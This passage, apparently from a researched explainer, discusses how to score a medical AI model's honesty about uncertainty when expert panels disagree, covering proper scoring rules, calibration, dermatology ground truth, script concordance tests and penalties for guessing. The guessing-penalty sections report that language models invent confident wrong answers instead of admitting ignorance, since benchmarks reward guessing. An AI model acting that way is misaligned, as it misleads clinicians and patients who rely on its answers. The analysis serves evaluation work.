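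Some medical data, including HealthBench and *CheXthought*, already have judgments from at least two experts for nearly every case. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest another source of labels, training a small model on repeated answers from a larger one. This supplies as many labels as needed, but they reflect only what the larger model would say. If the larger model invents three names for the drug's target, the small model will learn that the question has three answers.

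### When experts share mistakes

This arithmetic assumes that the two readings of a case are independent. Suppose every scan divides doctors evenly, but half the time the second doctor sees the first one's report and copies it. Both labels are then positive on 37.5 percent of the scans, and the calculation gives 0.125 when it should give zero. The model appears to have half the maximum possible ignorance, even though its prediction of 50 percent is exactly right.

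Two readers' answers can also be dependent even if the readers never meet. Suppose half of all hospitals teach doctors to put a cast on a certain kind of fracture and the other half teach them not to. If each scan is read twice at one randomly chosen hospital, the two readings always agree, and the calculation gives 0.25. It then counts a genuine dispute within the profession entirely as the model's ignorance. Drawing the two readers at random from the whole profession would avoid this.

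Independent mistakes cause the opposite problem. If every scan has a clear answer but each doctor is wrong 10 percent of the time, two doctors will differ on 18 percent of the scans. The calculation then gives 0.16 for the model's ignorance instead of 0.25, and wrongly counts the rest of its uncertainty as ambiguity. Two labels can separate the model's ignorance from disagreement among experts, but they can't show whether the experts disagree for good reasons. The pictures that Ahdritz and colleagues' model rated as most ambiguous were mostly of low quality, so sharper photographs would probably have settled many of them.

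Mistakes that experts share are harder to detect because they produce agreement. If every pathologist on a panel missed the tiny invasive cancer that two of the three breast specialists overlooked, every pair of labels would agree on the wrong diagnosis. A model that had learned to give that diagnosis would have full confidence and an estimated error of zero. These methods measure only how well a model matches its experts, so they can't show whether the experts are right.

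Later events can sometimes reveal who was right, for instance if a missed cancer grows. But as Ahdritz and colleagues point out, a health outcome happens only once per patient, so it provides a single label. Nobody can repeat it to see how else it might have turned out. Experts can read the same slide many times, but they can still all be wrong.

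## How should honest uncertainty be defined and scored?

With several expert readings of each case, a developer can grade a model's uncertainty as well as its answers, but must first define honest uncertainty. At least four definitions are in use, and a model that meets one can score poorly under another. For contested cases, the most defensible method is to have the model give a probability for each answer and to score those probabilities against each expert's reading rather than the majority reading. The model must also predict how often two experts would agree, so that the developer can distinguish expert disagreement from the model's ignorance.

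### What each definition asks of a model

| Definition of honesty | Biopsy on which pathologists split 5–3–2 | Drug target the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence equals the chance of being right | 50% for "atypical" if any one pathologist's reading is the key, near 100% if the most common reading is | 50% for protein A, if such guesses are right half the time |
| The answer distribution matches that of experts | 50%, 30% and 20% for the three readings | 100% for the right protein, which the model can't identify |
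| The model reports how contested the case is and how sure it is of that | "Pathologists split about 5–3–2, and I am fairly sure of that" | "Experts would all name one protein, but I don't know which" |
| The model abstains when it does not know | Unclear, because the model knows the split but there is no single answer to know | "I don't know" |

The first row describes calibration. This works for the drug, but for the biopsy someone has to choose what counts as "right", and the honest figure can be 50 percent or nearly 100 percent depending on that choice. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025) questions whether calibration is desirable at all in models meant to behave like people. It compares models with people on questions that have no correct answer.

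Matching the experts' distribution is honest only if the user sees the distribution. If a model samples its replies in the experts' 5–3–2 proportions, each user gets a single reading, and half of them are told "atypical" with no hint that the experts disagreed. Stating the split in each reply avoids this. In tests by Ni and colleagues, stated splits were also closer to human disagreement than sampled ones.

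Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model that fits its training text well will invent some facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but then its replies no longer match the distribution of the text.

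Having the model report contestedness and confidence separately is the most demanding of the four options for the model and the hardest to score, but it is the only one that always produces different replies for the biopsy and drug cases.

### One slide and two models

Suppose three of five pathologists who read a slide call it atypia, and assume for now that the whole profession would also split 60–40. Model A gives atypia a probability of 60 percent, and model B gives it 99 percent.

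Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the recorded label. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome, which is 1 for atypia and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both. Model A's Brier score is 0.4² = 0.16 for each reading of atypia and 0.6² = 0.36 for each other reading, so its average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

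| Score | Model A (60%) | Model B (99%) | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | Right | Right | Neither |
| Log loss against the majority | 0.51 | 0.01 | B |
| Brier score against the majority | 0.16 | 0.0001 | B |
| Expected log loss against individual readings | 0.67 | 1.85 | A |
| Expected Brier score against individual readings | 0.24 | 0.39 | A |

Both formulas are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. The ranking of the two models flips because changing the label changes what they are forecasting. With the majority label, they are forecasting whether most pathologists would say atypia, so B's near-certainty is justified, but with individual readings they are forecasting what the next pathologist would say.

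To see why individual readings reward matching the panel, let q be the share of pathologists who say atypia and p the model's probability. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the (p − q)² term depends on the model, and it is zero when p equals q. For model B, that term is 0.39², or 0.15, and the remaining 0.24 comes from the pathologists' disagreement. Log loss splits in the same way, into the entropy of the experts' distribution and a KL divergence.

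Because of the term q(1 − q), evaluators should compare a score with the best possible score, not with zero. Model A's 0.24 is worse than the scores models get on clear cases, but no model could do better on this slide. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes a related point about accuracy. If pathologists split evenly, an expert's reading and a coin toss each match a random colleague's reading half the time.

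The choice between log loss and the Brier score matters when some readings are recorded wrongly. Log loss has no upper limit, so a model that assigns 99.99 percent probability to the correct diagnosis incurs a loss of 9.2 nats each time a pathologist ticks the wrong box by mistake. The Brier score never exceeds 1 per reading, so it is safer when nobody has checked the labels for errors.

### Calibration against the majority label

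Calibration studies usually record one label per case, often the majority's. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can penalize a model whose confidence matches the split among human labelers. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. Suppose the pathologists divide 60–40 on every slide in a test. Model A always picks the majority's label but is only 60 percent confident, so its calibration error is 0.40, compared with 0.01 for Model B.

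Baan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on about 1,500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. An ideal predictor that reproduced the human split on every pair had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model that was right on 74 percent of the pairs, had an error of only 0.14.

Temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes a model's probabilities more or less concentrated, reduced RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03. By that measure, the model's uncertainty looks almost perfectly honest. But the average distance between its probabilities and the split in human judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction left fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that matched the human split almost exactly.

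These pairs came from a collection chosen for borderline agreement, so the effect would be smaller on ordinary data. The majority label is also defensible when a hospital decides by committee, because the hospital may want to know what the committee will conclude, and 99 percent can be an honest figure for that. "Most pathologists would say atypia" and "the next pathologist will say atypia" are different claims, and a model can be calibrated on both if its output specifies which claim each probability refers to.

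Baan and colleagues propose replacing calibration error with three measures, which compare a model with people on entropy, on the ranking of the answers and on the full distribution. The third measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. They describe it as a proper scoring rule, but it isn't one when each case has only a few readings. Against single readings, model A's average distance is 0.48 and model B's is 0.40, so the overconfident model scores better. The same happens with panels of five. If 90 percent of experts agree on an answer, a model that gives it 90 percent probability has an expected distance of 0.118, while one that gives it 100 percent has 0.100. The distortion is small with 100 judgments per item, as in their data, but most medical datasets have far fewer, so squared distance or log loss is better for them.

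Calibration and agreement with people need not conflict in practice. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) measured both in the same settings and found that fine-tuning models to follow instructions made both significantly worse. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's was generally weak to moderate. Human-like uncertainty was easier to detect in the models' internal activations than in their output, so a model may contain some of the information needed for an honest report without expressing it.

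### How much can five readings show?

Small panels are noisy. If 90 percent of pathologists would call a slide benign, a panel of five will still include two or more dissenters 8 percent of the time. If a panel votes 3–2 for atypia, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all pathologists who would say atypia runs from about 15 to 95 percent. Scoring a model against such a panel arguably rewards it for matching chance variation in the votes.

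The noise does less harm to an average than to a single case. If each slide has n independent readings, the expected squared distance between the model's probability and the panel's share is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)/n

The noise adds the same amount to every model's score, so the model whose probabilities are closest to the whole profession's readings still has the best expected score. One reading per slide is enough to rank models A and B. Over 100 slides like the one in the example, the average gap between their Brier scores would be 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.04.

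However, this protection disappears if evaluators use the same readings to select the contested cases and score the models. Suppose that 90 percent of pathologists would agree on each of 900 slides in a set of 1,000, and that they would split 60–40 on each of the other 100. A panel of five would split 3–2 on about 73 of the clearer slides and 58 of the contested ones. More than half of the "contested" test cases would then be slides on which nine in ten pathologists agree, and a model that honestly said 90 percent would look overconfident on them. Evaluators can avoid this by selecting cases with one panel and scoring models with another. The sentence pairs that Baan and colleagues used meet this standard, because their creators chose each pair using five earlier votes and then collected 100 new ones.

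### Skin conditions without a certain diagnosis

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to carry the noise in a panel's judgments through to the final score. It uses a dermatology dataset in which classifiers choose among 419 skin conditions based on three photographs. For each case, several dermatologists listed the possible conditions in order of likelihood. Earlier evaluations merged the lists by giving each condition a weight of one divided by its rank, and treated the condition with the highest total as the truth.

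Stutz and colleagues instead treat the correct distribution over conditions as unknown. They use a statistical model to infer many plausible distributions from the dermatologists' lists. The spread among these distributions shows how unsure the evaluator should be about expert opinion, while the entropy within each one shows how contested the case is. They measure annotation certainty as the share of these distributions in which the same condition comes first.

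A simple version with the biopsy shows how the two levels come apart. Assume that before anyone reads the slide, every possible split in the profession is equally likely:

| Readings for and against atypia | Share for atypia | Probability that most pathologists would say atypia |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 60% | 66% |
| 30–20 | 60% | 92% |
| 300–200 | 60% | Nearly 100% |

More readings settle what the profession thinks, but the slide stays just as contested.

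In the skin data, at least a quarter of the cases had substantial annotation uncertainty. A classifier's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on which plausible set of labels the researchers treated as correct. Scoring against a single merged label usually overstated performance. When the researchers required a classifier's top two or three conditions to match the dermatologists' top two or three, accuracy dropped sharply and the ranking of the four classifiers changed.

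In one case, six dermatologists examined a lesion, and their lists showed that either hemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) or melanoma (a dangerous cancer) could be the leading condition. One classifier included both in its top three, but another left out melanoma, so its top three contained the leading condition in only 70 percent of the plausible distributions under one statistical model and 52 percent under the other. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty on average, but the risk level remained unclear in many cases.

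The method has three important limits. It relies only on the dermatologists' lists, so it can't separate disagreement caused by ambiguous photographs from disagreement caused by bad labelling. It also requires a number for how much to trust the dermatologists. The researchers could not estimate this number, so they tried different values. Finally, the adjusted accuracy depends only on which conditions a classifier ranks highest, so it would give models A and B the same score.

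A model can also express uncertainty by offering a set of answers. Conformal prediction sizes these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) reports that sets calibrated on voted labels to cover 72 percent of cases fell short by 10 percent on average when checked against the dermatologists' own annotations, so the voted labels had again made the model look more reliable than it was. Calibrating on labels drawn at random from the experts' distribution removed the shortfall.

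### When a later test proves the panel wrong

Matching experts is the wrong goal if the experts are mistaken. In the breast biopsy study, two of three specialists at first missed a tiny invasive cancer that the panel later confirmed. Suppose one model gives invasive cancer a probability of one third, in line with the specialists' first readings, and another gives it 90 percent. Scored against those readings, the first model has a log loss of 0.64 and the second 1.57, where lower is better. Scored against the confirmed diagnosis, the losses are 1.10 and 0.11. Scoring against the first readings therefore favours the model that is more likely to miss the cancer.

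When a later test establishes the diagnosis, its result should be the label. An evaluator can then apply the same proper scoring rule, with one label per patient. But outcomes are often missing, and they can depend on the treatment that followed the first diagnosis. Atypia is even harder to score, because pathologists define the category and no later test shows whether a slide belonged in it. For such cases the experts' readings are the best reference available, and a model's report should be labeled as a forecast of expert opinion.

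### Scoring two forecasts

As with the X-rays, one reading per case still isn't enough to distinguish disagreement among experts from the model's ignorance. A model that assigns every slide a 60 percent probability of atypia has an expected Brier score of 0.24 whether pathologists split 60–40 on every slide or 60 percent of the slides clearly show atypia and the rest clearly don't.

A second forecast can separate the two situations. The evaluator asks the model how likely two independent pathologists are to agree on the slide, then scores the reply against actual pairs of readings. On a slide that divides the profession 60–40, two readers agree with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. On a clear slide, they always agree. Suppose two models both say 60 percent for atypia but differ in the second forecast:

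| Second forecast | Expected Brier score if every slide is contested | Expected Brier score if every slide is clear |
|---|---|---|
| "Two pathologists would agree 52% of the time" | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| "Two pathologists would always agree" | 0.48 | 0 |

The model that describes its own situation correctly gets the better score in each column. In effect, it has reported separately how contested the slide is and how much it knows. This scoring uses the same pairs of labels as the methods of Johnson and colleagues and of Ahdritz and colleagues, and it shares their weakness of requiring the two readings to be independent. It doesn't require access to a model's internal workings, so a clinic could apply it to a commercial model through ordinary prompts. It is unclear whether current models would forecast expert agreement well, since GPT-5.4 had already seen the physicians' ratings when it described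 disputes well.

### Script concordance tests

Medical schools have scored students against panels of experts who disagree for decades. In a script concordance test, students read about a patient, a suggested diagnosis or treatment, and a new finding. They then rate whether the finding makes the suggestion more or less likely to be right, usually on a five-point scale. An answer's score is usually the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If ten experts split 5–3–2, the three answers score 1, 0.6 and 0.4, so students get partial credit for a defensible minority view.

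McCoy and colleagues (2025) turned the format into a benchmark for language models, with 750 questions from ten international datasets. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, which summarises the study, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of ten models at 67.8 percent. GPT-4o scored 63.9 percent, DeepSeek R1 55.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1 percent. The study compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The models matched or beat students on several exams but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

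The kinds of mistakes the models made are more informative than their total scores. Models, especially those trained to reason, chose the extreme ends of the scale too often. Models also changed their estimates when the new finding was irrelevant. The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* describes an earlier run with four models, in which the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5 percent and GPT-4o 63.6 percent, the reverse of their usual order on medical benchmarks. This resembles the finding by Ni and colleagues that reasoning-trained models were worse at predicting how people split. But o3 is also a reasoning model and came first in the larger study, so reasoning training alone can't explain the low scores. All of these models are now well out of date.

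The format gives partial credit for minority answers but none for predicting that the panel is divided, so it is an incomplete test of honest uncertainty. A model that always picks the panel's most popular answer scores 1 on every question. If the panel splits 50/30/20, a model that samples its answers in those proportions scores an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.76. Evaluators could fix the scoring with the same questions by asking for a probability for each point on the scale and applying a proper scoring rule to the panel members' individual answers.

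The format could also show how a model's uncertainty changes as information arrives. *ER-Reason* (2025) builds such questions from real emergency department notes and arranges them in sequence, so each one tests how a model revises its beliefs at the next stage of the same case. If a test result ends a dispute, the dispute was resolvable, and an honest forecast of disagreement should fall once the result is in.

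### Penalties for guessing

Most benchmarks for language models use neither probabilities nor panels. They award a point for the right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

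c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when c is greater than t, so a model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents a later version of the argument. It calls tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations and suggests converting existing benchmarks to this form.

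For the drug, the proposal works well. A model that gives protein A a 50 percent chance should abstain at a threshold of 0.75, because answering would cost it a point on average. For the slide that divides pathologists 60–40, the result depends on the answer key:

| Reply, at a threshold of 0.75 | Key is the majority reading | Key is one pathologist chosen at random | Key accepts any defensible reading |
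|---|---|---|---|
| "Atypia" | 1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| "Not atypia" | −3 | −1.4 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Three in five pathologists would say atypia" | No rule | No rule | No rule |

None of the keys rewards the most informative reply. The majority key rewards a flat statement of atypia and deducts 3 points for a reading that two in five pathologists share. If the key is a random pathologist's reading, the model scores best by abstaining, even though it could report exactly how the profession divides. If the key accepts any defensible reading, the model can state either one as settled fact without penalty.

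Kalai and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the choice between correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but defend it as an improvement on having only two options. They also say that questions whose meaning depends on hidden context fall outside their definition of an error, and that a model can signal uncertainty in other ways, such as hedging or asking a question. OpenAI's web summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, notes that some real-world questions are inherently unanswerable and that models can abstain when uncertain. But a question about a contested biopsy can be answered, because "three in five pathologists would say atypia" is an answer that other pathologists can check.

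AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, includes a "hallucination rate." This rate takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and gives the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the figures show how much models of similar accuracy can differ in how often they abstain on questions they don't answer correctly.

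The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model got right. GPT-5.5's rate of 86 percent applies only to the 43 percent of questions it did not get right, so it answered about 37 percent of all questions wrongly, or 0.65 for every right answer. Live in the Future mistakenly divided the 86 percent by the model's accuracy of 57 percent and concluded that it gave 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. A model could also reach a rate of zero by never answering.

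Such a rate would have the same problem with contested cases as the penalties do. With one accepted answer per question, a defensible minority reading counts as a hallucination, and a grader would have to force a description of the dispute into one of the existing categories. A low rate is good evidence that a model admits gaps in its factual knowledge, but little evidence of how it handles questions on which experts disagree.

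### Are "aleatoric" and "epistemic" the right labels?

Some researchers criticize the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of uncertainty methods, reviews the criticism. The classical way to separate the two types requires a probability distribution over a model's parameters, which is rarely practical for a large language model. By the survey's account, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) object to the concepts themselves because the standard definitions "directly contradict each other" once a model works as an agent in conversation with a user. They propose studying underspecification (what the user left out), interactive learning (what the agent can find out by asking) and the uncertainty that the agent expresses in its output.

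Conversation makes uncertainty harder to classify, as the question about the snake in *The Jungle Book* shows. If the system must answer at once, the spread between the two actors is irreducible, because the question doesn't specify which film the user means. If the system can ask, one reply removes the spread, so the uncertainty is reducible even though the original question and the model's knowledge are the same.

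Defenders can answer that the labels were always relative. Hüllermeier and Waegeman define both kinds of uncertainty with respect to a fixed set of inputs, outputs and possible models. Given fixed available information and a fixed reference distribution, the entropy of p* and the KL divergence from it are well defined and don't contradict each other. The objection is stronger against treating the labels as permanent properties of a question, as developers do when they call a biopsy's uncertainty irreducible without asking whether another stain is available.

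Liang and colleagues take no side but ask where in a model's computation a method measures uncertainty. In their framework, too, the label can shift. Two replies with the same meaning but different wording differ only at the token level, so the difference between them can count as epistemic at one level and aleatoric at the other.

They also distinguish uncertainty from confidence, which is more useful for scoring. They define uncertainty as the spread in a model's predictions, which has no true value to compare it with, and confidence as the model's belief that its answer is correct, which can be compared with whether the answer is correct. By these definitions, semantic entropy can be honest or dishonest only once a developer attaches a claim to it, such as "this answer is probably wrong" or "experts would disagree". An evaluator can test either claim without deciding whether to call the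 score uncertainty or confidence. So far, researchers have mostly tested the claim about wrong answers. The survey's four targets for evaluating uncertainty methods are correctness, grounding in the supplied context, underspecified questions, and faithfulness, and they don't include disagreement among experts.
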